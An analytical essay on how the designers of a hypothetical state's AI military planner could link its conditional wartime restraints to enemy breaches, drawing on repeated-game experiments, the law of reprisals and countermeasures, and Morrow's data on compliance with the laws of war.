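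In some repeated games, a player can fix the other's average payoff whatever the other does. Ueda (2025), in *Properties of zero-determinant strategies in multichannel games*, proves that a player can do this across a set of linked games only if it could already do so in at least one of them alone. For example, the prisoner's dilemma allows such control, but matching pennies, a guessing game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, does not. A player who links the two can sometimes fix the combined payoff. Ueda leaves open whether the result helps with realistic problems, but it fits the economists' finding that a player can carry leverage from one game to another only if it has some to begin with. A shared state will not make Brenn care about Aldora's restraints if it cares little about any of them to begin with.

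Donahue and colleagues find some benefit from linking even identical games. Linking does not change the possible outcomes, but many more strategies then sustain full cooperation, so players who search at random are more likely to find one. This matters less to designers, because they write the planner's rule directly.

Some limits can hold without support from the others. In a coordination game, each side prefers to cooperate as long as the other does, so cooperation can last without any threat. When Donahue and colleagues included such a game, linking slightly lowered cooperation. The limit on mining the strait may be of this kind, because both states trade through it and neither would gain much by closing it first. Under a shared state, any dispute over power stations or satellites could end that limit too. The threat to mine the strait would add little deterrence, since Brenn may doubt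 that Aldora would block its own trade over a damaged power station. The border line gives Aldora more leverage, because Aldora would gladly strike beyond it and Brenn would suffer badly if it did.

### How far the games resemble a war

In these models, players see each other's moves and seldom make mistakes. Donahue and colleagues report that their results hold for different error rates as long as errors are rare, and they set the rate at 1 percent in their simulations of players who remember their own moves. War produces more confusion than that, and under a shared state each false alarm affects every limit. Montez and colleagues cite earlier work by the economists Thomas and Willig, who called this effect contagion and showed that linking games can do more harm than good when players observe one of them very poorly. Satellites may be an example, since Aldora could find it hard to tell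 an attack from a malfunction. Including the satellite limit in a shared state would then make the other three limits depend on the least reliable evidence.

Leverage also requires every limit to depend on the same enemy's conduct. Basak and Sengupta (2024), in *Evolution of cooperation in multichannel games on multiplex networks*, simulated players who had one set of neighbours in the first game and another, partly overlapping set in the second. A player could link the games only against a neighbour it met in both. Linking produced more cooperation when the two sets overlapped enough and players seldom misremembered what others had done. A war between two states meets the overlap condition, but a war between alliances may not, because one ally may attack the power station while another may have the most to lose beyond the border line. Aldora's threat would then deter the attacker only if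 the other ally could restrain the attacker.

Even a single enemy may not weigh its restraints together. Psychologists and economists call it narrow bracketing when a player revises its conduct in one game without considering the effect on another. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* reports simulations in which this reduced cooperation in both games when the same two players met in both. In Brenn, the equivalent would be a missile force that picks its targets without considering what the army or the foreign ministry would lose. Such a force would treat the power station as a separate matter, and a threat against the factories would affect its choices only if someone above it could connect the two.

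The games also start afresh in every round and do not affect one another, so a player who stops punishing can restore exactly what it took away. But Aldora cannot rebuild Brenn's factories as a reward for better behaviour, and strikes on power stations may weaken the air defences that protect everything else. Wide retaliation can therefore use up the leverage that a shared state is supposed to provide, and the models omit this effect.

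### What people did when they could link their games

Montez and colleagues tested the leverage argument in a laboratory in Lausanne with 436 students, who played pairs of prisoner's dilemmas. In both games, each player earned 135 points in a round if both cooperated and 60 if both defected, and a player who cooperated alone earned 45. A player who defected alone earned 144 in the "easy" game and 216 in the "hard" one, where the temptation was much greater. Some students played both games with the same partner, so they could punish a defection in one game by defecting in the other. The rest had a different partner in each game.

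Each match ran for at least three rounds, then continued after each round with a probability of 10, 50 or 90 percent, depending on the group. A threat works only if the match is likely enough to continue for it to be carried out. In theory, the unforgiving strategy Grim can sustain cooperation in the easy game if the chance of another round is at least 11 percent, and in the hard game if it is at least 52 percent. If the players link the two games, Grim can sustain cooperation in both from about 38 percent. Linking should therefore make cooperation possible in the hard game at 50 percent. At 30 percent it should do harm, because cooperation could be sustained in the easy game alone but in neither game once they are linked.

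A shared compliance state that never restores its limits after a violation applies the Grim strategy to all of them at once, so its power to deter violations depends on both sides expecting the war to continue. As the war nears its end, the limits that are least tempting to break could last longer under separate triggers than any limit could under a shared state.

In the experiment, students cooperated about as much on average with one partner as with two, even at a probability of 50 percent, where the theory predicted the clearest gain. The students did link their games, however. Among those in the 50 percent group who had just cooperated in both games and met a single defection, 25 percent of those with one partner defected in both games in the next round, compared with 15 percent of those with two. Students with one partner were also more likely to overlook the defection entirely (30 percent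 compared with 17 percent).

Montez and colleagues then ran a second experiment with 128 new students, again at 50 percent. This time, in each round, the students played the hard game and learned its result before they played the easy one. A defector could no longer profit from both games before the other player reacted, so the theoretical threshold for linked cooperation fell to about 6 percent. This order is probably closer to war, where belligerents can often respond to one breach before the next. The table gives the share of rounds that ended in each outcome at 50 percent.

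| Mutual cooperation in ... | Both games at once, same partner | Both games at once, different partners | Hard game first, same partner | Hard game first, different partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| both games | 24% | 14% | 41% | 23% |
| the hard game only | 1% | 7% | 3% | 8% |
| the easy game only | 17% | 26% | 7% | 29% |
| neither game | 58% | 53% | 49% | 40% |

Students who played both games with the same partner were more likely to end up cooperating in both or in neither. When they played the games at the same time, 82 percent of outcomes fit this pattern, compared with 67 percent for students with different partners. When they played the hard game first, the figures were 90 and 63 percent. Leverage did help the hard game in that second experiment, where players reached mutual cooperation in 44 percent of rounds with one partner and 31 percent with two. But the share of rounds with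 no mutual cooperation in either game was also higher with one partner, at 49 percent compared with 40 percent. Overall cooperation was 60 percent with one partner and 57 percent with two, and neither this nor the students' earnings differed significantly. *Multigame Contact* (Laferrière, Montez and colleagues, 2024), the published version of the study, also reports no increase in overall cooperation and calls multigame contact a double-edged sword.

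Whether this trade-off is worthwhile for Aldora depends on which outcome it most wants to avoid. If losing the limit on power stations would be a disaster and the others matter less, a better chance of keeping all four limits could justify a greater risk of losing them all. But if the worst outcome is a war with no limits left, the experiment is evidence against a shared state.

Earlier experiments on companies in several markets gave mixed results. Montez and colleagues list several that lend some support to the theory, one that found no effect and one that found a negative effect. Studies of real industries, including cement, airlines and hotels, have found signs that companies compete less when they meet in several markets, but it is hard to show that the contact itself is the cause.

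A newer test is less encouraging. In *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games*, Hauser and Hilbe, who had both worked on the 2020 model, tested its prediction on 316 students in Britain. In each of at least 20 rounds, a player could give up 2 points to give the other player 4 in one game and 3 in the other. Some students played only one game, and others played both. In the 4-point game, students who played only that game cooperated 78.6 percent of the time, compared with 60.5 percent for those who played both games with the same partner and 62.4 percent for those who played them with different partners.

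Students with the same partner in both games again linked them. In the higher-benefit game, they cooperated with an estimated probability of 90.5 percent after their partner had cooperated in both games, but only 64.8 percent if the partner had defected in the other game. When students had a different partner in each game, a defection in the other game made almost no difference. Linking the games did not increase cooperation. It also cannot explain all of the shortfall in cooperation, because students who played two games were already less cooperative in the first round, before there was anything to punish. Playing two games at once may itself change how people behave.

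Neither experiment compared the two planner designs directly, which would require students to play both games with the same partner, half of them bound to a linked rule and half to an unlinked one. The students chose their own responses from round to round, and nothing bound them to a threat made in advance. Aldora could announce that a single breach will release every conditional limit and build that rule into its planner, which might deter Brenn better than a student's unspoken readiness to retaliate deters a partner. A fixed rule would also exclude the leniency that 30 percent of the students in the first experiment showed towards a single defection, unless the designers wrote leniency into it. Montez and colleagues found it puzzling that people did not simply unlink their games when linking went badly, an option that a planner with a shared state would not have.

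### One rule to state, check and announce

The other argument for a shared state is simplicity. Aldora's government can state the whole rule in one sentence. An officer who has seconds to judge an option needs to know only one fact about the enemy. An inspector examines two sets of permissions, one for a compliant Brenn and one for a Brenn in breach, whereas four separate triggers produce 16 possible sets and forty produce more than a trillion. A short, sweeping threat is also easier for Brenn to understand and remember than a list of forty matched conditions.

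A shared state looks simpler mostly because it leaves out work that someone still has to do. Before "enemy compliant" can turn false, an officer or a sensor has to establish that the enemy breached a particular counterpart, and each kind of breach needs its own evidence under either design. If the designers write separate triggers as explicit rules, each limit depends on one counterpart, so an inspector can read forty short rules one at a time instead of working through a trillion combinations. A planner that has learned its limits in training is harder to inspect, because nobody can read a list of rules to confirm that it keeps the limits separate.

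A record that contains only "enemy compliant: false" is also a poor basis for an audit, because it leaves out which act released the limits, who confirmed that act and on what evidence. Aldora can record these details beside the shared variable, but it will then keep much the same list that separate triggers require.

The announcement is simplest before the first breach. Afterwards, Brenn cannot tell from the words "not complying" how to recover Aldora's restraint. Aldora may also have promised more than it is willing to do. If it declares every limit void over one power station but then leaves the strait open to protect its own trade, Brenn will have reason to discount the next announcement.

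Commanders can have a simple summary without a shared rule. A single warning light could show at a glance that Brenn had breached at least one counterpart, with the four limits listed beneath it and the lapsed ones marked. The light would not affect what the planner was allowed to propose. This works well for four limits, but with forty, an officer under pressure might still misread the list. The argument from simplicity therefore still has some merit when there are many limits and little time to approve an option.

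## Designs between the two, and limits that no breach can release

International law forbids states to make some wartime limits conditional on enemy compliance, so no government can lawfully threaten to drop all its limits in response to a breach. The designers of Aldora's planner have to separate out these unconditional limits before they decide how to connect the rest. For the rest, they can borrow from treaties on weapons and trade, which already connect obligations in ways that fall between separate triggers and a single shared state.

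### Restraint that the enemy cannot forfeit

A belligerent reprisal is an otherwise unlawful act of war that a state commits to make its enemy stop breaking the law. In July 1863 Abraham Lincoln ordered reprisals because Confederate forces were killing and enslaving captured Union soldiers. For every soldier killed in violation of the laws of war, the Union would execute a Confederate prisoner. For every soldier enslaved, it would put a prisoner to hard labour until the Confederacy released that soldier. The order in effect set two separate triggers, and the one for enslavement included a rule for ending the response.

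Both responses would be illegal today. Moir, in *Reappraising Reprisals against Enemy Civilians in Customary International Humanitarian Law*, traces how states narrowed the practice. They banned reprisals against prisoners of war in 1929. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 added the wounded, the sick, the shipwrecked, medical staff and civilians in occupied territory, and a 1954 convention added cultural property. Additional Protocol I of 1977, which 174 states have joined, goes furthest. Its Articles 51 to 56 forbid reprisals against:

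- civilians and civilian objects
- historic monuments and places of worship
- things a population needs to survive, such as crops and drinking water
- the natural environment
- dams, dykes and nuclear power stations.

These states can therefore take reprisals only against combatants and other military objectives, which they may attack anyway. Such an attack is a reprisal only if the method is normally unlawful, such as using a forbidden weapon. If a treaty bans the weapon under all circumstances, as with chemical weapons, they may not use it even in reprisal.

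Customary law sets strict conditions on the reprisals it still permits. The enemy must have broken the law first, and the aim must be to restore compliance, not to take revenge. The state must try other remedies, give notice and announce the act as a reprisal. It must keep the act proportionate, authorise it at government level and stop once the enemy complies. The response need not be of the same kind as the violation, though an identical one is the easiest to defend as proportionate.

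The general law of treaties also treats humanitarian rules as a special case. Under Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (FCDO, 1980), a material breach by one side can entitle the other to suspend a treaty "in whole or in part". Paragraph 5 withholds that right for provisions that protect people in humanitarian treaties, especially those that ban reprisals. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) likewise holds in its online casebook that there is "no reciprocity in respect for treaties" in this field. Under its list of customary rules, the duty to respect humanitarian law does not depend on the enemy's conduct. The rules also ban reprisals against people and objects that the Geneva Conventions protect, and give no right to reprisals in civil wars.

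If Aldora has joined the Protocol, it needs to split its limit on power stations in two. A station that serves only homes and hospitals is a civilian object, and Aldora may not strike it however many Aldoran stations Brenn destroys. A station that supplies arms factories may be a military objective, in which case sparing it goes beyond what the law requires. Lawyers call withdrawing such a concession retorsion, an unfriendly but lawful act that is not subject to the strict conditions on reprisals. Only this second part of the limit can be conditional. The limits on civilian satellites and merchant shipping in the strait need a similar split. The border line is simpler, because crossing it lets the planner look for lawful targets in more places without making any unlawful target lawful.

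Designers can give an unconditional limit no trigger, so the planner has no record of enemy conduct to check before applying it. They may also let Brenn's abuse of prisoners release the conditional limits, since a state can use retorsion in response to any kind of wrong.

### Britain's condition on protecting civilians

States disagree most about reprisals against civilians in the enemy's own territory. Britain accepted Articles 51 to 55 of the Protocol on the basis that any enemy would "scrupulously observe" the same obligations. *The Geneva Conventions Act (First Protocol) Order 1998* (1998) records that, if an enemy makes serious and deliberate attacks on civilians or protected objects, Britain regards itself as entitled to take measures the Articles would otherwise forbid, as far as they are necessary to make the enemy stop. The enemy must first have ignored a formal warning, and the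 decision must come from "the highest level of government". The measures must also be proportionate, end when the violations end and include nothing the 1949 Conventions prohibit. Hansard (1998) records a minister telling Parliament that Britain was reserving its right to "threaten reprisals" if an enemy attacked its civilians.

France, Germany, Italy and Egypt made vaguer declarations about responding by means that international law allows, which leaves open whether it allows reprisals against civilians. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that customary law forbids such reprisals in every armed conflict, but Britain's military manual rejects that ruling and several scholars have criticised the tribunal's reasoning. The ICRC casebook lists civilians among those against whom reprisals are "always prohibited", yet the ICRC's own study of customary law found it difficult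 to conclude that a specific ban had formed. Moir thinks a customary ban probably exists but probably does not bind Britain or the United States, because both have consistently opposed it.

The United States applies the argument from leverage to civilians, objecting that a ban on reprisals removes a deterrent that protects them on all sides. Moir endorses the usual reply that reprisals tend to fall on people who had no part in the original violation and to provoke further breaches. The risk of false alarms strengthens that reply for an AI planner, because restoring a wrongly released limit on attacking civilians will not help those already killed.

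Even in a government that shares the British view, ministers would have to decide on this release themselves, though the planner might collect the evidence and draft the warning. When the designers write the rule, they would also have to settle a point that the British text leaves unclear and that ministers can leave open until a war. The text permits measures otherwise prohibited by "the Articles in question", which could mean only the Articles that the enemy has broken or all those from 51 to 55. On the narrow reading, which is close to separate triggers, an enemy that destroyed crops would put only its own food and water supplies at risk. On the broad reading, which is close to a shared state, it might expose its civilians to direct attack.

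### Groups of related limits

The 1925 Geneva Protocol bans the use of poison gas and bacteriological weapons in war. Britain, France, the Soviet Union and many other states joined on the condition that it would cease to bind them towards an enemy whose forces, or whose allies' forces, failed to respect it. A gas attack could therefore lift the ban on gas, but it had no effect on the rules about prisoners or hospitals. This is close to a separate trigger, but because the Protocol covers two kinds of weapon, a gas attack could in principle also lift the ban on bacteriological weapons. When the United States joined in 1975, it avoided that result by making only its ban on gas conditional.

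Aldora's designers could deliberately group some limits so that a breach of any counterpart in the group releases every limit in the group but none outside it. Power stations and the border line are the obvious candidates, since in the earlier worked case Brenn valued restraint at the line enough for a linked threat to protect both. The strait and satellites can keep their own triggers, the strait because both states want it open anyway, and satellites because attacks on them are hard to tell from malfunctions.

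If errors are independent and the monthly false-alarm rate is again 3 percent, a false alarm releases both limits in the group in 1 − 0.97², or 5.9 percent, of months. The two limits with separate triggers bring the expected total to 0.18 limits wrongly released per month. That is about 50 percent more than with four separate triggers, but well under half the figure for the simplest shared state.

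Brenn would find the group harder to recognise than a response in kind. Gas and germ weapons are obviously related, but power stations and a border line have little in common except their value to Brenn. Aldora would have to announce the connection, and if it has overestimated how much Brenn values the border line, it could lose both limits.

Grouping also leaves some limits without support. If Brenn owns no satellites, a separate trigger will not protect Aldora's satellites, so Aldora might add satellites to the group. The group would then have at least one false alarm in 8.7 percent of months, and the border line would depend partly on how well Aldora can diagnose why a satellite has gone silent.

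### A ladder from responses in kind to wider ones

Some legal systems let a state respond to a breach of one obligation by breaching a different one, but regulate how it does so. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out rules for such countermeasures in 2001. A state takes a countermeasure when it responds to another state's breach by breaching an obligation of its own, without using force. The two obligations need not be the same, but the countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury and, as far as possible, leave the state able to resume its own obligations afterwards. It may not affect fundamental human rights or the humanitarian rules that forbid reprisals. The commission therefore accepts that a breach of one limit can release another, except for a fixed set of unconditional limits.

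The World Trade Organization goes further and ranks the possible responses. If the country that lost a trade dispute has not complied within a reasonable time and the two sides have failed to agree on compensation, Article 22 of the WTO's dispute rules lets the winner ask for permission to suspend trade concessions. The winner should first seek to suspend concessions in the sector where the violation occurred. If that is not "practicable or effective", it may turn to other sectors under the same agreement. If that would not work either and the circumstances are serious enough, it may turn to a different agreement. It must give reasons for leaving the original sector. The suspension is temporary and must be equivalent to the harm.

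All goods count as one sector, so a country with a complaint about steel can raise tariffs on cheese and stay within the same sector, while services are divided into eleven sectors. A planner's designers must also decide how broadly to define each class of act. They could treat "attacks on energy" as one class, or give power stations, pipelines and fuel depots a class each.

A version for Aldora might work like this:

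1. A confirmed breach releases the matching limit.
2. If Brenn continues for 30 days after a public warning, or if a response in kind would cost it nothing, the planner may also propose acts under one further limit, which the government named in advance.
3. If another 30 days pass without a change, the government may release other conditional limits one at a time, giving its reasons for each.

Under this ladder, Aldora still responds to ordinary breaches in kind, which keeps its response clear. Unlike separate triggers, the ladder also lets Aldora respond to an enemy that has nothing similar to lose. Compared with a shared state, it gives Brenn several chances to stop before the war widens, and Brenn can learn something from each further step about how seriously Aldora regards the breach.

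However, the delay weakens the threat. In the terms of the earlier model, a Brenn that buys its electricity abroad gains 1 in each round by attacking power stations and loses nothing when Aldora responds in kind. Mutual restraint at the border line is worth 3 a round to it, a benefit of 4 minus a loss of 1. Under separate triggers, the attacks benefit Brenn for as long as the war lasts. Under the simplest shared state, Brenn loses that 3 a round from the next round onwards. If a ladder waits three rounds before it releases the border line, Brenn can attack for three rounds, gain 3 and stop just before the release. It could then start again. Aldora would do better to shorten the wait after each repeated offence, or to remove it.

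Waiting does help with false alarms, because it gives Aldora time to discover its mistake. If a review clears four out of five false alarms within the 30 days (an invented figure), the chance that a false alarm on a given limit reaches the second step is 0.03 × 0.2, or 0.6 percent a month. Across all four limits, the ladder would wrongly release about 0.14 limits a month, only slightly more than separate triggers.

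The ladder can also turn an error into a real conflict. Suppose an accident wrecks Aldora's power station, and Aldora blames Brenn and destroys one of Brenn's. Brenn, which had done nothing, attacks a second Aldoran station in return. The planner now records a breach that has continued after the warning, and it moves to the second step on evidence that Aldora's own mistake produced. A review therefore has to examine the first incident, even when nobody doubts the later ones. In the WTO, a panel finds a violation before any retaliation starts, and an arbitrator can rule on whether the response is excessive. Aldora, by contrast, is judging its own case, and its officials will be reluctant to find that they started the exchange.

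### A shared state that needs two breaches

Treaty law often disregards minor breaches. The right to suspend a treaty under Article 60 requires a material breach, such as the violation of a provision essential to the treaty's purpose, and Britain's statement requires attacks that are serious and deliberate. Seriousness is a sensible test for ministers and lawyers, but it is hard to write into a planner, and a count of breaches is easier. The variable "enemy compliant" could stay true until Aldora has recorded breaches of two different counterparts, then become false and release all four conditional limits at once.

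Suppose that false alarms are as frequent as before and independent, and that Aldora clears the count at the end of each month. The shared state then fails only if at least two false alarms fall in the same month. To find that chance, subtract from 1 the chance of no false alarm and the chance of exactly one:

> 1 − 0.97⁴ − 4 × 0.03 × 0.97³ ≈ 0.005

The state fails in about 0.5 percent of months, or roughly once in 16 years. Each failure releases four limits, so an average of about 0.02 limits are wrongly released per month, a sixth of the number under separate triggers.

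| Design | Limits wrongly released per month, on average | Chance that all four lapse wrongly at some point in a year | What one real attack on a power station releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate triggers | 0.12 | 0.9% | The limit on power stations |
| Power stations and border line grouped, others separate | 0.18 | 5% | The limit on power stations and the border line |
| Response in kind first, everything after a second breach | 0.13 | 6% | The limit on power stations |
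| Shared state that needs two breaches | 0.02 | 6% | Nothing |
| Shared state that needs one breach | 0.46 | 77% | All four limits |

The last column shows that under the two-breach rule, Brenn can break any one counterpart without losing any of Aldora's restraint, and it will naturally choose the one it most wants to break. Separate triggers would at least let Aldora respond in kind. The two-breach rule strongly deters a second kind of breach, because Brenn would then lose all of Aldora's restraint, but it does even less than separate triggers about an enemy that breaks one limit and keeps the rest.

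Aldora can fix much of this by combining the rules, as in the third row of the table. The first breach releases the matching limit, and a breach of a second counterpart releases the others. The expected number of wrongly released limits rises only to 0.13, because two false alarms seldom coincide. Brenn always loses some protection with its first breach and risks losing much more with its second. But if it keeps to one class of act, it loses only the matching protection, so an enemy that gets its electricity from abroad can go on attacking power stations. Aldora would need a group or a ladder to deter that.

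Clearing the count every month also makes a wrongful release less likely. If Aldora never cleared it, two false alarms several months apart would be enough to release the limits, and the chance of a wrongful release within a year would rise from 6 percent to 36 percent. But monthly clearing lets Brenn attack a power station in March and a satellite in April without consequence. A sensible compromise is to remove alarms that a review finds to be false and keep confirmed breaches on record. However, once one confirmed breach is on record, a single false alarm about any of the other three counterparts releases all the limits. The chance of that is 8.7 percent a month, not far below the 11.5 percent for the simplest shared state. The protection against error is therefore weakest after a real attack, when frightened officials are most likely to misread an accident.

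Errors that share a cause weaken the two-breach rule further. The figure of 0.5 percent depends on false alarms being independent, but one corrupted data feed could produce false reports of attacks on power stations and satellites in the same hour. Suppose each counterpart still has a false alarm in 3 percent of months, but in 1 percent of months a common fault sets off all four together. The state then fails in about 1.2 percent of months, more than twice the earlier figure. If every false alarm came from that common fault, waiting for a second breach would not spare Aldora any wrongful releases, and the two-breach rule would wrongly release as many limits as separate triggers.

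Shared analysts can have a similar effect even when the sensors are sound. A team that has just concluded that Brenn attacked a power station may be more likely to attribute a satellite's silence to an attack. If a first false alarm raised the chance of another within the month from 3 to 20 percent for each remaining counterpart, the chance of at least one more would rise from about 9 percent to 49 percent.

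Aldora could require that the two breaches be detected by different sensors and judged by teams that do not see each other's findings. That would restore some independence but make real breaches harder to confirm. If each team confirms nine out of ten real breaches, Aldora will confirm both of two real breaches only 81 percent of the time, and in the remaining cases the shared state will still record Brenn as compliant.

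## Whether breaches of different limits go together in real wars

A planner with the simplest shared compliance state reacts to one breach as though Brenn had broken every limit. The threat of that reaction may deter Brenn whatever kind of enemy it is, but the assumption about Brenn is accurate only if belligerents who break one limit tend to break the others too.

### How much one breach reveals

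Suppose, with invented numbers, that Brenn is either lawless or selective. In the first month of the war, a lawless Brenn breaks any given limit with probability 0.9. A selective Brenn breaks limit A, which it finds tempting, with probability 0.3, and limit B with probability 0.05. Aldora starts out thinking there is a 20 percent chance that Brenn is lawless. For either kind of Brenn, breaking A makes it no more or less likely to break B.

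Before the war, Aldora should expect a breach of B with a probability of

> 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22

Then Brenn breaks A. The chance that Brenn is lawless and breaks A was 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.18, and the chance that it is selective and breaks A was 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.24. The probability that Brenn is lawless therefore rises to 0.18 ÷ 0.42, or about 43 percent, and the chance of a breach of B becomes

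> 0.43 × 0.9 + 0.57 × 0.05 ≈ 0.41

The breach of A nearly doubles the risk that Brenn will break B, to 41 percent. That is a good reason to move satellites or reroute ships, but a planner that treated B as already broken would be wrong more often than right.

The result is sensitive to the starting guess. If Aldora had put the chance that Brenn is lawless at 28 percent instead of 20, the chance of a breach of B would have been just above one half. No intelligence staff could justify choosing one of those starting guesses over the other.

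It also matters which limit Brenn breaks.

| What Aldora has seen by the end of the month | Chance that Brenn is lawless | "Enemy compliant" in the simplest shared state |
|---|---|---|
| A broken, B not yet known | 43% | False |
| B broken, A not yet known | 82% | False |
| A broken, B kept | 7% | False |

A selective Brenn hardly ever breaks B, so a breach of B is strong evidence that Brenn is lawless. If Brenn has broken A but not B by the end of the month, it is less likely to be lawless than Aldora thought before the war, because a lawless Brenn would probably have broken both. The shared variable has the same value in all three rows.

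### Twentieth-century wars, issue by issue

James Morrow has done the most to replace such invented numbers with data from real wars. His draft chapters in IILJ's *Hauser Globalization Colloquium Fall 2009* (2009), the papers of a New York University seminar, cover wars between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991. He and his assistants split each war into pairs of enemies that fought each other and judged how each side treated the other on nine issues: aerial bombing, ceasefires, chemical and biological weapons, civilians, cultural property, conduct at sea, prisoners of war, declarations of war, and the wounded. For example, France's treatment of German prisoners in the First World War and Germany's treatment of French prisoners are separate cases.

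The coders rated the severity and frequency of violations on four-point scales, and Morrow combined the two ratings into four levels of compliance. He had direct evidence for 947 cases, leaving out declarations of war, which come up only once.

| Level | What it means | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full compliance | No reported violations | 385 (41%) |
| High compliance | Minor violations, or infrequent major ones | 306 (32%) |
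| Low compliance | Frequent major violations, but the side did not ignore the standard | 195 (21%) |
| Noncompliance | Major violations on such a scale that the standard meant nothing | 61 (6%) |

Enemies tended to behave alike on the same issue. In Morrow's comparison, the two sides' compliance levels matched in 580 of 1,066 cases (54 percent) and differed by at most one level in more than 90 percent. If the levels had been unrelated, about 33 percent would have matched. Some of the agreement comes from the issues themselves, since most states refrain from using gas whatever the enemy does. After accounting for the issue in a statistical model, Morrow still finds that states tend to answer violations with violations.

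The issues differed a great deal. The counts below are of pairs of enemies.

| Issue | Pairs of enemies | At least one side committed violations | Both did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | 102 | 23 | 9 |
| Ceasefires | 34 | 21 | 15 |
| Aerial bombing | 80 | 60 | 27 |
| Conduct at sea | 50 | 38 | 16 |
| Cultural property | 33 | 32 | 29 |
| Wounded | 59 | 57 | 40 |
| Prisoners of war | 85 | 79 | 62 |
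| Civilians | 90 | 88 | 79 |

The coders' assumptions make the lower rows look worse than the evidence alone would. When the coders knew nothing about how one side treated civilians, prisoners or the wounded, they assumed that its soldiers had committed occasional violations, because even disciplined armies do. For gas and conduct at sea, they assumed none. Even so, gas is clearly more like limit B in the worked example, and the protection of civilians is more like limit A. Learning that an enemy has used gas should change Aldora's opinion of that enemy much more than learning that some of its soldiers have killed civilians.

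The severity of violations also varies with whether the state ordered them. In the IILJ draft, Morrow separated cases in which the state decided to commit the violations from those in which individuals acted against its policy. One in five of the state-ordered cases reached the worst level, compared with about one in a hundred of the others.

### The theory of firewalls

Morrow thinks that treaties restrain belligerents mainly by shaping what each side expects of the other, including how it will respond to a violation. If both sides expect the response to stay within the same issue, a breakdown of the limits on treatment of prisoners need not end restraint in the use of gas.

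Morrow's basic model of the laws of war has no firewalls. Two states agree before a war not to use certain strategies, and once either side uses one of them, all the others become available again. This amounts to a shared compliance state. That firewalls exist is a further claim about how states apply the laws of war in practice, and Morrow tested it separately.

Firewalls would be most useful where issues differ in what Morrow calls noise, the difficulty of telling what the other side is doing. Any soldier with a rifle can shoot a man who is trying to surrender, even if his government has forbidden it, but he cannot use gas unless his commanders issue it. Without a firewall, crimes that a government had tried to prevent could lead the enemy to abandon its restraint on a weapon that the government had kept under full control.

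### The test

Morrow could not estimate how each side's conduct on one issue depended on the enemy's conduct on all the others, though that would have been ideal. *Modeling Minutia* (Morrow 2009), the statistical companion to the draft, explains why. Each side's conduct influences the other's, so he needed outside factors that each shifted the enemy's conduct on one issue alone, and he had too few of them.

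He used a rougher method, starting with a model that predicted each side's compliance on an issue from the enemy's compliance on the same issue and from other factors, such as the balance of power and the treaties each side had ratified. He then calculated the residual, which is how much better or worse the side behaved than the model predicted. If states often responded to the abuse of prisoners by attacking civilians, then when one side treated prisoners worse than predicted, the other would tend to treat civilians worse than predicted.

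Eight issues make 28 pairs of different issues. At the threshold Morrow used, chance alone would produce about three correlations.

| Whose conduct he compared | Significant correlations | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| One side on one issue, its enemy on another | 5 of 28 | 3 | 2 |
| One side on one issue, the same side on another | 15 of 28 | 15 | 0 |

Between enemies, the result was close to what chance would produce. In the strongest of the five correlations, an unexpectedly bad record on cultural property went with an unexpectedly good enemy record at sea, which is the opposite of what retaliation across issues would produce. Morrow called this weak evidence that firewalls exist in the draft, while the index of his 2014 book, *Order within Anarchy*, lists a "lack of statistical evidence for" them. Both descriptions are fair, because firewalls would produce a result like this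 one, but so would a test too weak to detect retaliation across issues. Morrow also warns in the draft that the method would miss such retaliation if it tended to occur alongside something the model already accounted for, such as very intense fighting.

The second row bears more directly on the shared state because it shows that a side that behaves badly on one issue often behaves badly on others. The correlations formed two clusters. One linked aerial bombing, chemical weapons and conduct at sea, all of which commanders largely control. The other linked the treatment of civilians, prisoners and the wounded, whom any soldier can harm. Morrow suggests that a government that has openly decided to break one centrally controlled limit has little reason to observe the others, and that the second cluster reflects armies whose discipline has collapsed or never existed.

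The record gives some support to using one shared compliance state to forecast the enemy's conduct, but very little to the idea that governments regularly respond to a breach of one limit by dropping a different one. A planner can use the shared state for forecasting without letting a breach of one limit release the others.

Aldora's four conditional limits resemble the first cluster. Only a state can order a campaign against power stations, and Morrow's coders counted illegal mining among the violations at sea. Twentieth-century wars provide little evidence about attacks on satellites, but these also require a top-level decision. If Brenn deliberately bombs a power station, Aldora should worry more about its satellites and the strait. Abuse of Aldoran prisoners by Brenn's guards would be weaker evidence about either, which is a reason to keep it out of the shared variable unless Brenn's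 government ordered it.

These correlations can't give a planner the probabilities it needs. The draft reports which ones passed the test but not how large they were. The cases also overlap, since the First World War alone yields up to 44 pairs of enemies, and Germany or Austria-Hungary appears in half of them. A coder who relied on one harsh history of an army might have given that army low scores on several issues.

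### Why codings of whole wars hide the sequence

Each coding sums up a side's conduct over an entire war. French forces used gas on a small scale early in the First World War and on a large scale from the Battle of Verdun in 1916, and the coding describes their conduct after Verdun. A table of these codings can show that both sides ended up using gas, but not which side was responding to the other. Morrow says in the draft that he would have preferred a dated list of every violation, but belligerents hide too much for anyone to compile one.

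Morrow collected the date of each side's first violation on an issue, where he could find it. Once one side had violated a limit, the chance that the other would follow on the same issue within five days was almost five in six. This may reflect fast retaliation in kind, but it could also happen if both armies start committing violations when heavy fighting begins. Morrow notes that the dates do not prove that the second side was retaliating.

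Dates can mislead even more when the violations are of different limits. In the war between Iran and Iraq, Iran committed the first serious violation against prisoners that Morrow could date, in March 1983, and Iraq was the first to use gas, in October of that year. Morrow attributes the gas to Iraq's worsening position on the battlefield. Iran had more men and was pushing into Iraqi territory, and Iraq used mustard gas to stop it. Somebody looking for a cross-limit response could easily use the dates to connect the gas to Iran's violation against prisoners.

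### Limits that failed separately

The clearest case of one limit surviving after another failed is Europe in the Second World War. Britain, France and Germany publicly promised not to bomb civilians when the war began, and they also publicly committed not to use gas. The promise on bombing broke down in 1940, and by the end of the war bombers had destroyed much of urban Germany. The restraint on gas largely held, although Morrow records some German use against the Soviet Union.

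The limit on gas held under considerable strain. In December 1943 a German air raid on the Italian port of Bari released mustard gas from an American ship, and the Allied commander, Dwight Eisenhower, tried to keep the accident secret. In 1944 Churchill wanted to retaliate for German V-weapons (flying bombs and rockets) with gas attacks on German cities, but the attacks never took place. Under the simplest shared state, the bombing of cities would have released the limit on gas years earlier.

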